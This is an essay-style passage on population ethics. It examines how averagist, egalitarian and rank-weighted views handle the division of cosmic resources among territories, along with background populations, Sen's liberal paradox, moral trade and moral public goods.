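The most promising defence is that societies matter morally in their own right, and that how well a society is doing depends on its average. We do compare countries this way. A society would then be defined by how closely people live and work together, so redrawing a map would not change the world's value. But if two societies gradually merged, the world's value could still fall from 55 to 10.9 without anyone's life getting worse. It is hard to believe this would be a disaster. Comparing countries by their averages may be a good way to judge governments, but it doesn't follow that the world is better when more of its societies have high averages.

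Rank-weighted views have the same problem with borders. In the earlier example with Cecil at 150 in B, ranking everyone made it better to give Ann 10 units than to give Bob 20. If A's owners rank only A's people, Bob moves from third to second, and giving him the 20 units becomes better, by 60 to 50.

A follower of Buchak could defend the second ranking by arguing that neither option affects Cecil, so he is not among the disappointed people to whom we owe a justification. This is a reason to leave him out, and it would apply even if he lived next door. But it concerns what A's owners owe to the people their choice affects, so someone who adopts it has given up ranking whole worlds by rank-weighted welfare, at least when deciding what to do.

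### Counting only people one can still affect

Another restriction limits the comparison to people one could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas discuss it as the causal domain restriction, a term Nick Bostrom used in his work on infinite worlds. An averagist who adopts it counts only people in her causal future, roughly the region of space and time that a signal sent now could reach. The restriction has some appeal because it would explain why the welfare of ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant to whether we should have children, and because averagists would no longer need to guess how many beings live beyond our reach.

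Limiting the comparison to people A's owners can affect would not free them from considering B as long as they could still send a signal there. It would exclude only people in the past and in territories too far away to reach.

Tarsney and Thomas give an example of how it can go wrong. Two agents, here called Una and Dev, both want the highest average among people in their own causal future, and both know all the facts. Una first chooses whether to create one person at 0, who will die before Dev chooses, or one person at −1, who will be born after Dev chooses. Dev then chooses whether to create three people at 5 or one person at 6. The table shows the average each would calculate.

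| Una creates | Dev creates | Una's average | Dev's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Una creates the person at 0, Dev won't count that person and will create one person at 6, so Una's average will be 3. If she creates the person at −1, Dev will have to count them and will create three people at 5 to dilute the effect, so Una's average will be 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1, a life worse than nothing, only to influence Dev, who shares her theory. But the first row was better for both of them, with an average of 3.75 instead of 3.5 by Una's count and 5 instead of 3.5 by Dev's.

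The restriction causes this problem. If Dev counted everyone, he would respond to the person at 0 by creating three people at 5, since 3.75 is more than 3. Una could then safely create the person at 0. Tarsney and Thomas note that one person making both choices could face the same problem, but might avoid it by sticking to a plan. Una and Dev would need an agreement, which Dev would prefer to break when the time came.

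The same thing can happen to a territory's plans over time. Suppose B has chosen *many*, and averagists are planning the settlement of A while B is still within reach. They count B's 100 billion people, so they choose *middling*, which gives an average of 14.6. By the time anyone settles A, the expansion of the universe has carried B out of reach. The settlers count only the people in A, so they choose *few* instead, which lowers the average across both territories to 10.9. The planners would have called this a mistake, and the settlers haven't discovered anything the planners didn't know.

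Tarsney and Thomas's main objection is that the restriction gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better, which is much of the appeal of judging actions by their outcomes. This seems decisive against an averagist who uses the restriction. Being unable to affect people explains why we have no reason to spend resources trying to help them, but not why we should leave them out of an average that is supposed to measure how good the world is. A total utilitarian can ignore people out of reach without any special rule.

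The restriction may not solve the problem, since many people within reach will live at the same levels whatever we choose. Averagists who adopt it, or who take averages only within borders, avoid some inconvenient comparisons, but their view gives them no good reason to do so. The same is true of telic egalitarians who count inequality only between connected groups. Deontic and relational egalitarians do have a reason to limit the comparison. They can insist on a fair division and fair dealings afterwards, and then accept other territories becoming much richer or poorer than their own.

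## Lives that no party can affect

Averagists who count everyone must count the dead and anyone living in galaxies that no party will ever reach. They know very little about most of these lives, but Tarsney and Thomas prove that if there are enough such lives, averagists can plan their own territory without considering anyone else's. Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman, who sketched the argument without the theorems in a 2014 blog post.

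On the average view, if no one else exists, raising 10 billion people from welfare 1 to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5. Tarsney and Thomas reverse this verdict by adding 10 trillion others who exist whatever we do. If these others have an average welfare of 0, raising the 10 billion people adds about 0.001 to the world's average, while creating 10 billion new people at 1.5 adds about 0.0015. Creating new people becomes better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, the same threshold as under total utilitarianism.

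The 10 trillion are a background population, which means that their number and welfare stay the same whatever the parties choose. Their identities can vary. If every plan for territory C includes 20 billion people at welfare 30, those 20 billion belong to the background even if different people would be born under each plan.

### The averagist case

Let the background contain N people with average welfare c, and suppose a party can add either population X or population Y. The earlier formula gives the change that adding X makes to the world's average:

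(total welfare of X − c · |X|) / (N + |X|)

The top line is the value of X on a critical-level view, where each life counts for the amount by which its welfare exceeds c:

V_c(X) = Σ X(w) · (w − c)

So an averagist prefers X to Y exactly when V_c(X)/(N + |X|) is greater than V_c(Y)/(N + |Y|). If N is far larger than |X| and |Y|, the two denominators are almost equal, and the averagist ranks X and Y as the critical-level view does. When V_c(X) is greater than V_c(Y), the two views are certain to agree once

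N > (|X| · V_c(Y) − |Y| · V_c(X)) / (V_c(X) − V_c(Y))

The critical-level view is additive, so an averagist with a large enough background can treat each territory separately. The next table applies this view to the example menu for four background averages, with figures in billions.

| Use of one unit | Background at 0 | At 10 | At 20 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 1000 | 0 | −1000 | −4000 |
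| Middling | 900 | 600 | 300 | −600 |
| Few | 100 | 90 | 80 | 50 |

With a background average of 0, the averagist ranks the three uses as a total utilitarian does. At 20, she prefers *middling* and considers *many* worse than leaving the territory empty. At 50, she considers only *few* better than leaving it empty. Of the three uses, she ranks *many* first when the background average is below about 1.4, *middling* between about 1.4 and 27.6, and *few* above that. If the average is above 100, she would rather leave the territory empty.

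The background must be larger when the options are closer in value. If its average is 0, the averagist prefers *many* to *middling* only when the background contains more than 600 billion people. If its average is 1.4, the two options are almost equally good and the background must contain more than 30,000 billion. If its average is 50, *few* is best whatever the background's size.

These figures leave out B, whose people also affect the average. If the background average is 0 and the background contains more than 1,200 billion people, twelve times the population of *many*, then *many* is the best choice in A whatever B does. With a smaller background, A's best choice can depend on B's. With 1,000 billion, for example, A's averagists should choose *many* if B has chosen *few*, but *middling* if B has chosen *many* or *middling*.

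### Variable-value views

The variable-value formula used earlier, total welfare divided by (population + k), ranks worlds exactly as averagism would if there were k extra people at welfare 0. The earlier table of best choices in A for different values of k therefore also shows the best choices for averagists with background populations of different sizes.

If there is a real background of N people with average welfare c, the holder of this variable-value view ranks options like an averagist with N + k background people, whose average welfare is Nc/(N + k). As N grows, that average approaches c, so averagists and holders of variable-value views converge on the same critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for variable-value views in general, including those that apply an increasing function to average welfare as well as to population size.

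No single background size is large enough for every variable-value view, because such a view can stay close to total utilitarianism up to any population size. With the formula above, the critical level is within 1% of c only when N is at least 99 times k. Two people who accept this kind of view but disagree about k could therefore choose different uses of A given the same background.

### Egalitarians become prioritarians

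Egalitarians need to know the whole distribution of welfare in the background, because its average says nothing about inequality. Suppose that distribution stays fixed while the background grows. On the total version of two-factor egalitarianism, with weight *a* on the mean absolute difference, the value of adding one person at welfare w approaches

f(w) = w − 2a · MD(w, D) + a · MD(D)

Here D is the distribution of welfare in the background, MD(D) is its mean absolute difference, and MD(w, D) is the average distance between w and the welfare levels in D. A newcomer adds her distance from everyone else to the total inequality, and the formula counts each pair twice, which gives the second term. She also increases the number of people the formula divides by, which gives the third.

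The result is a prioritarian view, because f rises with welfare but less steeply at higher levels. A gain counts for 1 + 2a times its size if the person is worse off than everyone in the background, and 1 − 2a times if she is better off than everyone in it. With a = 0.25, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5.

In the earlier example, the choice between giving 10 more units to the people at 100 and 8 more to the people at 20 depended on whether B's people were at 10 or at 50. If B is tiny compared with a background where everyone is near 0, both gains count at half their size, so A's owners should choose the 10 units, whatever the level of B's people.

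Suppose next that everyone in the background lives at the same level. If that level is 0, a total egalitarian with a = 0.25 ranks *many* first, with 500 to 450 for *middling*. If it is 20, *middling* wins by 750 to 500. If it is 50, *many* scores −1000, *middling* 600 and *few* 75, so she chooses *middling*, while an averagist would choose *few*.

By egalitarian standards, neither territory could improve the world alone when both had chosen *middling*. If there is a large background population at welfare level 0, each can do so alone by switching to *many*.

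Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general version of this result. It covers average and total egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality, as long as the penalty depends smoothly on the distribution of welfare. The limiting view is always additive. It is a form of prioritarianism if raising someone's welfare never makes the world worse, and neither does transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one without changing their order.

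The theorem is least informative when a = 0.5, the edge of the permitted range. The squared rank weights in Buchak's start-up example match an average egalitarian view with this value. The multiplier for people who are better off than the entire background is then zero, so if everyone in the background lives at 0, all three uses on the menu tie in the limit and the theorem does not determine which is best.

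### The exception: geometric rank weights

Rank weights with a positive floor come close to total utilitarianism in a large world, as before. Asheim and Zuber's geometric weights shrink towards zero, and the limit is very different. Suppose N people live at 100 in the background, and a party can add either two people at 99 or one person at 98 and another at 1000. Adding the two at 99 scores higher by

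β − β² − 900 · β^(N+2)

With β at 0.8, this is positive once N is at least 37. One extra unit for the worse-off newcomer then outweighs 901 units for the better-off one. As N grows, no gain to the better-off newcomer would be enough.

Tarsney and Thomas show that if the background includes people below, between and above all the welfare levels at stake, geometric rank-discounting approaches the critical-level version of leximin whose critical level is the highest welfare in the background. A's owners can again ignore B, but the resulting advice is extreme. If the best-off people in the background have welfare above 100, all three uses on the example menu make the world worse. *Few* is the least bad, and the best plan for A is to leave it empty. Rank-discounters would say the same about B and every other territory that couldn't offer lives at least as good as the best anywhere. The same feature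 of the view leads to the Snobbish Conclusion.

### Concern for other territories remains

With a large background population, averagists' choices in their own territory no longer depend on what happens in other territories, but they still care what happens there. How much they object depends on the background. If its average welfare is 0, A's averagists and B's total utilitarians both want B to choose *many*.

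If the average is 20, B's choice of *many* lowers the value of the world by 1000, whereas *middling* would have raised it by 300. If the average is 50, *many* lowers the value by 4000, while A's averagists can achieve at most 50 in their own territory, so B's choice would matter to them 80 times as much as their own. Unlike before, their complaint doesn't depend on how they use A, and B's owners can learn what the complaint is before either territory contains anyone.

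The background also changes what a larger share is worth. When averagists had 99% of the resources, total utilitarians had 1% and nobody else existed, the world average was 54.8 out of a possible 100. Now suppose there is a very large background and measure value per unit of resources on the critical-level view:

| Background average | Best possible value | Value with the 99–1 split |
|---|---|---|
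| 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 20 | 300 | 287 |
| 50 | 50 | 9.5 |

At 50, the averagists need more than 98.8% of the resources to think the settled universe better than an empty one. This is because a large background population makes averagism linear in resources, so each extra unit the total utilitarians get does as much harm as the last. This linearity also changes averagists' attitude to gambles over shares, since doubling their territory now doubles what they can do with it.

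### How many such lives there are

Tarsney and Thomas estimate a lower bound on the number of past animals. At least 10^11 wild mammals are alive today. They suppose that there have been at least that many at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that one in ten dies each year. Multiplying these figures gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. The same method, with 10^13 vertebrates alive at a time, gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years.

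These figures are cautious, because most small animals die much sooner than a ten-year lifespan implies. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* assumed one death per animal per year, so its count of mammals was ten times higher. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, so animals make up nearly all of the known background on either estimate.

The main assumption is that mammals, or all vertebrates, have welfare that counts. Some readers suggested to Tarsney and Thomas that simple animals should count as less than one individual each. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has proposed a weight of 1/50 for a mouse. If every past mammal had that weight, the background would still be about 10^16. Weighting by both lifespan and number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas also object that unequal weights conflict with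 giving everyone's interests equal consideration.

Whether 10^13 or 10^20 is enough depends on how many lives are at stake. Tarsney and Thomas consider a case in which 10^10 people exist now, at welfare 1, and another 10^17 will exist, at welfare 2, only if humanity avoids a catastrophe. Roughly that many future people could live on Earth if today's population lasted for another billion years. The catastrophe has a probability of one half, and they ask how much welfare each person alive now should give up to reduce that probability slightly.

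| Background, at average 0 | Welfare worth giving up per unit of probability, for an averagist |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 10^13 | 4,000 |
| 10^20 | 20 million |

A critical-level view with a critical level of 0 gives 20 million in every row. With no background, an averagist would give up only 0.02 units of welfare per person to reduce the risk by one percentage point. With 10^13 background lives, she cares far more about the catastrophe, but doubling the future population would hardly change her answer. She agrees with the critical-level view only in the last row, where the background is much larger than the future population.

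The parties to a settlement would be dividing something much larger than Earth's future. Tarsney and Thomas cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, perhaps as digital minds. Suppose that *many* means 10^50 people in each territory and the other uses grow in proportion. With a background average of 0, *many* is certain to be A's best choice only if the background exceeds 1.2 × 10^51 lives. The number of past vertebrates is more than 10^30 times smaller than that. The firm estimates therefore help averagists plan for Earth's future but not for the division of galaxies.

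### Life beyond our reach

A background population large enough to matter for a division of galaxies would have to come from elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that we can observe about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as we could ever reach. They add that, because measurements show no curvature in the observable universe, the whole universe must be at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part, or 154 times larger than the part we could reach. If civilisations like ours arise independently in many places, more than 99% of them are beyond our reach, and their combined population would far outnumber everyone in a future that starts from Earth.

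Estimates of the universe's size rest on physical measurements, but nobody has found life elsewhere, and Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of other civilisations entirely speculative. They have much less confidence in this part of their argument than in the count of mammals. The universe may also be infinite. In that case, it seems that averagists should adopt the critical-level view, since we could change only a finite part of an infinite population. But this requires defining the average welfare of infinitely many people, which may depend on the order in which we count them.

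Distant civilisations may make poor background for another reason. Suppose that most of the universe's people live in civilisations run by averagists, and that each civilisation has the options in our example. If all the others chose *many*, the background average would be 10, and each civilisation should choose *middling*. If all the others chose *middling*, the average would be 30, and each should choose *few*. *Few* is the only option they can all choose without any of them having a reason to change. Averagists who can work out what similar averagists will do therefore choose *few*, as they would if nobody else existed, and they may again object to any neighbour who chooses *many*.

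### How well the others live

Even if the background is large enough, averagists need to know its average welfare to decide what to do. Tarsney and Thomas describe two possibilities. If small animals make up most of the background, the average is probably close to zero, because most of these animals die young. It may be slightly negative, because many of them experience more suffering than enjoyment. If advanced civilisations make up most of it, the average could be very high, very low or anything in between.

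These possibilities lead to opposite plans. On the first, *many* is the best use of A, and if the average is −1, even adding lives at −0.5 makes the world better. On the second, a civilisation of very happy people elsewhere would be a reason to choose *few* here, or to leave A empty. Egalitarians also need to know how welfare is distributed in the background, about which Tarsney and Thomas say even less. Inequality would be low if the background consisted mostly of animals with similar short lives, or of a single very equal civilisation.

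An averagist who is unsure of the background's average can sometimes compromise. Suppose she is certain that the background is enormous and the same size either way, but thinks its average is equally likely to be 0 or 50. To maximise the expected average, she should use the midpoint, 25, as her critical level. *Middling* then scores 150, *few* 75 and *many* −1500. She chooses *middling*, though she would have chosen differently if she had known the background's average.

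Uncertainty about the size of the background is a bigger problem, because averagists who maximise the expected average give too much weight to small populations. Suppose B has chosen *few*, and the background contains either 10,000 billion people at 0 or nobody. If those people exist, A's best choice is *many*, but it beats *few* by only 0.09. If they don't exist, *few* beats *many* by 89. A's averagists should therefore choose *few* if the probability of no background exceeds about 0.12%.

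The same reasoning applies to galaxies. Next to 10^50 people, the known animals of Earth's past make almost no difference to the average. Averagists who are 99% sure that the universe is full of other civilisations should still plan mainly for the 1% chance that it isn't, in which case the best use of their territory again depends on their neighbours' choices. Thomas's rule, which divides expected total welfare by expected population, would help. In the example with B at *few*, averagists using it would choose *many* unless the probability of having no background exceeded about 93%. But the rule still has the drawback described earlier.

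### What averagists give up

A large background population also weakens the case for averagism, which people adopt partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the background average is 0, averagists must say that adding slightly more than a trillion people at welfare 0.1 is better than adding a billion at 100. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition.

A high background average causes the opposite problem. In the earlier case, averagists preferred a third territory with a billion people at −50 to one with 100 billion at 10. Tarsney and Thomas state the general version, Strong Sadistic Addition: however terrible a population's lives are, adding it to some backgrounds is better than adding some population with good lives.

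Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the conclusions that averagists hoped to escape. Unlike someone with a fixed critical level, an averagist has to accept both kinds of result, and which kind applies to her choices depends on how well strangers live in places we will never see. They don't treat this as the main lesson of their theorems, but it counts against averagism. Someone who believes that the background population is large and has average welfare near zero would get the same practical advice from total utilitarianism, without having to estimate the welfare of animals that lived 60 million years ago.

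## Paying another territory to change

A background population can determine what averagists should do in their own share, but they may still care what their neighbours do. The settlement lets each party rule its own share, so averagists can't order their neighbours to change, but they could offer to pay them to do so.

### Rights that lead to an outcome nobody wants

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal because it lets other people decide your private matters. The natural remedy is to give each person the final say over their own. Sen proved that this remedy can conflict with even the weakest form of the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better.

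Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a man with lewd tastes. The prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, to shock him, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the prude has the final say over his own reading, nobody reading is better than the prude reading. If the lewd man has the final say over his own reading, the lewd man reading is better than nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so the ranking goes in a circle. Sen's theorem says that no rule can avoid such circles for every set of preferences if it follows preferences everyone shares and gives at least two people the final say over even one pair of outcomes each.

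The trouble arises only when people care a great deal about what happens in someone else's sphere, as the parties to a share-based settlement do. Suppose the example menu had a fourth use, *blend*, supporting 50 billion people at welfare 19.5, for a total of 975 billion. Averagists hold A, total utilitarians hold B, and both count everyone everywhere.

| A chooses | B chooses | World average | World total (billions) |
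|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | Many | 14.6 | 1900 |
| Blend | Many | 13.2 | 1975 |
| Middling | Blend | 23.4 | 1875 |
| Blend | Blend | 19.5 | 1950 |

If each party does what is best by its own view, A chooses *middling* and B chooses *many*. Both would prefer the last row, which has a higher average and total. But if only A moves to *blend*, the average drops, and if only B does, the total drops, so neither will move first.

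Robert Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't rank outcomes. When I decide whether to read a book, I fix one feature of the world, and society ranks only the options that remain. This suits a settlement, which gives parties control of land without ranking worlds, and it removes the circle but not the bad row in the table. Suzumura, an economist who has studied how to formalise such rights, describes Sen's result as a conflict between judging by outcomes and a claim of liberty that isn't about outcomes. These two parties judge everything by outcomes, so they have no reason to be consoled that each acted within its rights.

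### Giving up a right by contract

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes the proposal as a system that assigns outcomes to individuals, who then hold alienable rights over them. The prude has a right to leave the book alone, but if he exercises that right, the lewd man will read the book, and the prude likes that less than reading it himself. So he waives the right and reads. This removes the circle, and both men prefer the result to what their rights would have produced.

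The equivalent for territories is a contract about land use. A's owners give up their right to choose *middling*, B's owners give up their right to choose *many*, and both choose *blend*. Nobody has taken anything from either party, so the contract seems to respect the settlement completely.

Such a contract does change what the settlement is like to live under, though, because someone would have to check how many people live in B, just as someone has to check that the prude is really reading. A party that valued its share because it could live there without outsiders counting its children would find this a serious drawback. Some parties won't sign such contracts for this reason, but that isn't an objection to allowing them.

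The founders might instead try to write better rights from the start. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) supposes that rights come from a constitution that every member of the community has agreed to. A version of Sen's paradox can still arise, but if the drafters chose the right actions to protect, it should be rare and do little harm. By this test, religious practice in another galaxy is probably safe to protect, since few outsiders will mind it much, but population size is not. The drafters of a settlement that included averagists would know that some signatories care a great deal about how many people each of the other territories supports and how well those people live. On this reasoning, they should leave population size out of the protected sphere or expect to renegotiate it. But a total utilitarian might see no point in a share whose population others could limit.

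### Why an ordinary market won't do it

If galaxies were for sale, market prices might not account for people's concern about what others have. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues, Kirchsteiger and colleagues, 2011) studies competitive markets in which people care about what others consume. Under a separability condition, a person's own demand doesn't depend on what anyone else has. People who care about others then buy and sell exactly as selfish people would, so their market behaviour doesn't reveal their concern. In that case, the usual guarantee that a competitive market leaves no way to make everyone better off generally fails.

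Their condition concerns preferences over goods rather than rankings of populations, but it closely parallels the case of territories. A total utilitarian in B cares about A's people, but her plans for B don't show it. An averagist in A adjusts her plans to B's, so an observer could infer that she cares about B, but that inference doesn't raise the average.

Buying land on the open market also doesn't get the averagists what they want from B, which is fewer and happier people. Buying a galaxy gives them control of only that galaxy, so they need a contract that says how B will use the land it keeps.

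### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as an exchange, made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, after which each party thinks the world is better or its obligations are better met. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, quotes an earlier example of Ord's about charities that campaign for and against gun control. The charities could agree to cut their spending by equal amounts and give the money to something both sides value, such as aid to poor countries. This would leave neither campaign at a disadvantage.

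In Tomasik's own example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats are lost. Each side has an even chance of winning outright, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value is 50. If they instead got rid of 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and kept some of every species, both might value that certain outcome at 60. Both would gain because the ecologists care more about diversity and majestic animals than about termites.

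The parties to a settlement have already divided the resources, so we compare a deal with what each party gets from its own share. The first case uses the original menu and assumes that B's owners count only the welfare of people in B. They aren't total utilitarians in the usual sense, but there could be many parties like this, such as a church that wants as many happy members as possible and has no view about anyone else. They choose *many*, which gives B a total of 1000 billion.

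*Middling* yields 900 billion per unit, so B's owners need 1000/900 of a unit, or one unit and a ninth, to get the same total from it. A's averagists can therefore hand over a ninth of a unit on condition that B moves to *middling*. B then has 33.3 billion people at welfare 30 and has lost nothing by its own standard. Now that B's people live at 30, the best use of A's remaining eight ninths is *few*, with 0.89 billion people at 100. The world average is

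(33.3 · 30 + 0.89 · 100) / (33.3 + 0.89) ≈ 31.8

compared with 14.6 before. If A gives a fifth of a unit instead, B's total rises to 1080 billion and the average is still 31.5, so both parties are clearly better off.

A's averagists can do slightly better by giving all their land to B. They would use it for *few* in any case, so they lose nothing if B owns it and does the same, and the very happy people there then count towards B's total. With both units, B needs only one at *middling* and one at *few* to reach 1000 billion, and the world average rises to 32.3. Even if B's owners insisted on using both units for *middling*, the average would be 30, and an averagist would still accept the deal.

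### When the neighbour is impartial too

All this depends on B's owners not counting people in A. If they count welfare everywhere, as real total utilitarians do, they care how land is used but not who owns it, so A can't get them to change by offering galaxies. A's best reply to *many* is *middling*, which already gives the world a total of 1900 billion. The two parties would agree to something else only if it kept the total at 1900 billion or more and raised the average above 14.6.

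Nothing on the original menu does. Suppose the parties divide their two units in any way among the three uses, with x units at *many* and z units at *few*. The total, in billions, is

1800 + 100x − 800z

If no land is at *few*, the total is 1900 only with one unit at *many* and one at *middling*, which is what they already have. Moving land from *middling* to *few* lowers the total, and making up for it requires moving eight times as much land from *middling* to *many*. That adds far more people at 10 than it removes at 30, so the average falls. Raising the total above 1900 also requires more land at *many*, which lowers the average. So each party would refuse any change the other would like.

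Most people fall between these cases and care about outsiders to some extent. Suppose B's owners count each unit of welfare outside B as a fraction λ of a unit inside it. The table gives the highest world average that A can achieve by offering all its land, if B's owners must consider the deal at least as good as no deal.

| λ | World average with the best deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 |
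| 0.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.99 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 14.6 (no deal) |

A deal exists for any λ below 1, and it remains a good one until B's owners are almost fully impartial. So the neighbours willing to sell are those with some attachment to their own people. Total utilitarians have no such attachment, and in Forethought's picture of the divided future they take every galaxy outside the Milky Way.

Averagists can sometimes get total utilitarians to change too by changing how they use their own land, if total utilitarians consider the current use a great waste. Suppose again that averagists have 99 units, all at *few*, and total utilitarians have one unit at *many*, so that the average is 54.8. If the averagists move an eighth of a unit from *few* to *middling*, the world's total rises by 100 billion. It falls by the same amount if the total utilitarians move their one unit from *many* to *middling*. If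 both sides move, the total stays the same and the average rises to 82.2, without any land changing hands.

A large background population can have the same effect with equal shares. If its average is 50, A's averagists choose *few*, and the same exchange of an eighth of a unit works. On the critical-level view they then follow, the exchange raises the value that the two territories add to the world from about −3950 to about −630. If the background average is 20, they choose *middling* and again have nothing to offer.

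### Whether averagists are cheap to satisfy

Forethought argues that some views are so easily satisfied that a tiny fraction of all resources would give them a near-best future, and that we should therefore make sure they get that fraction. Averagism resembles these views because the world average can't exceed 100 on the example menu however much land there is, and a single unit of land is enough to reach 100 if nobody lives anywhere else. But unlike people who hold a bounded view on which one good galaxy achieves nearly everything, averagists need other territories to act, because the people living there affect the average.

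The next table shows how much a given share is worth to averagists when the holders of the remaining land would otherwise choose *many*. In the last two columns, averagists can make the best available deal with those holders.

| Averagists' share of resources | No trade | Neighbours count only their own people | Neighbours count everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 30 | 10.6 |
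| 50% | 14.6 | 32.3 | 14.6 |
| 90% | 24.6 | 100 | 24.6 |
| 99% | 54.8 | 100 | 82.2 |

With 1% of the resources, averagists can achieve almost nothing even when the neighbours are willing to trade, because they run out of land after compensating nine of the other 99 units. With 10%, they can just manage to move everybody to *middling* if they give up all their land. With 90%, they can give the neighbours enough land to match the neighbours' old total using *few* alone. The common-sense majority in Forethought's example asks for one galaxy in 20 billion. An averagist with a billion times that share still couldn't do much with it except trade it for consent, and only with people who are willing.

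Averagists care less about getting resources than about how other territories use theirs. They would give up their whole share if everyone else agreed to have small, very happy populations. Other parties might find that harder to accept than a request for half the stars.

### Who has to pay

Tomasik notes that trade between value systems in a market would have side effects on third parties, as pollution does. For example, some factions might run computations in which some of the processes suffer. People who care mainly about preventing suffering could give these factions stars and planets in exchange for using slightly costlier methods. He compares this to the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it would reach an efficient agreement whichever of them held the legal right.

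Many very different agreements can be efficient, meaning that nobody could improve on them without making someone else worse off. Under the settlement, B's owners have the right to choose *many*, so A pays. If the founders had instead ruled that no territory may hold people below the average without the averagists' consent, both territories would start at *few*, with an average of 100. A's averagists would already have the best available outcome and would refuse any offer to relax the rule. They would still let B's owners have all of A for nothing, as long as everyone there lived at 100, because they don't care who owns it. Even then, B's total would be 200 billion, compared with the 1000 billion it is sure of under the original rule. So for these parties, the assignment of rights matters more than any trade that follows it.

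The rule may depend on power rather than fairness. Tomasik thinks compromises inevitably reflect power, with each side getting about what it could expect from continuing to fight. Averagists are few, so they would be the ones paying unless their numbers grow.

The gains would shrink further if offers of payment offended people. Tomasik mentions Philip Tetlock's research on sacred values, which suggests that offering people money to compromise such a value can make them less willing to do it, though they are more open to trading it for another sacred value. Someone who believes that every good life is precious may see an offer of galaxies in return for fewer births as a bribe. She might be more receptive if the averagists offered to end some cruelty that she hates.

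The other difficulty is distance. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light years across. Tomasik calculates that one round of talks at its centre would take 110 million years, even if representatives travelled there and back as signals. There might be time for about 10,000 rounds before the expansion of the universe pulled the region apart, or fewer if the expansion lengthened the journeys. He concludes that it is easiest to make a deal before anyone leaves, either by allotting regions or by agreeing on one mixture of uses that everyone will spread.

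Total utilitarians and others with separable views can make a simple early deal, because what they want at home doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. An averagist's contract has to cover many more contingencies. In the worked example, A's best use of its land changes from *middling* to *few* as soon as B keeps its side of the bargain. If B's owners then found a way to support their people at 150, A's best use would change again.

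### A high average as a public good

In a future with thousands of territories, many parties might each care a little about the world's average, or about inequality between territories, but none enough to pay for an improvement alone. Forethought calls such improvements moral public goods, a term it takes from the researcher Paul Christiano. Many people want these goods to exist for moral reasons, and can enjoy their existence without paying. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that poverty distresses him and that he benefits equally from its relief whoever pays for it, so we might all be willing to give if everyone else did.

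In Forethought's illustration, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. They value the shared good a thousand times less than their own simulations and don't value other people's simulations at all. Acting separately, they all make simulations. If they all switch, they get a million galaxies of the shared good, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations.

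A high average can work in a similar way. Suppose 100 parties have one unit of resources each, and each party's score is its own territory's total welfare in billions plus ten times the world's average welfare. Each party scores 1000 + 100 = 1100 if they all choose *many*, and 900 + 300 = 1200 if they all choose *middling*. But a party that switches to *middling* alone raises the world average only from 10 to 10.06 and scores about 1001. If everyone else has already switched, a party that goes back to *many* scores 1293. Each party therefore scores higher by choosing *many* whatever the others do, and highest when the others all choose *middling*.

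The problem is worse here than in Forethought's illustration, where each galaxy devoted to the shared good adds the same amount. The average hardly moves at first, because the remaining people at 10 outnumber everyone else. When half the parties have switched, it is still only 14.6, less than a quarter of the way from 10 to 30. When 90 have switched, it is 24.6, and the last ten add more than the first fifty did. A scheme that persuades half the parties to contribute will therefore look like a failure to those who joined, and they may well leave.

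Pure averagists don't free-ride on each other. If two averagist territories could each pay B to choose *middling*, either would gladly do it, because the resulting average is the same whoever pays and neither wants its land for anything else. Free-riding arises among people who want a better world but also want to keep their own territory as it is, which probably describes most people.

### Taxes, contracts and shared values

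Governments solve ordinary free-rider problems by taxing everyone. Forethought is most optimistic about moral public goods when power is widely spread but a government can still tax people for goods they vote for. It warns against arrangements with millions of independent polities and no way to compel contributions. A share-based settlement with no authority above the shares is such an arrangement. The parties could create an authority with power to tax or to limit populations, but they would then be voting on how to use each other's territories, which the settlement was meant to avoid.

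Voluntary contracts would fit the settlement better, and the Forethought team was initially hopeful about them because very capable AI might make deals easy to draw up and promises credible. They now find the free-rider problem surprisingly hard to avoid, partly because technology may create new ways to free-ride. For instance, someone could alter their own mind to stop caring about a public good, then refuse to pay for it, saying truthfully that they don't value it.

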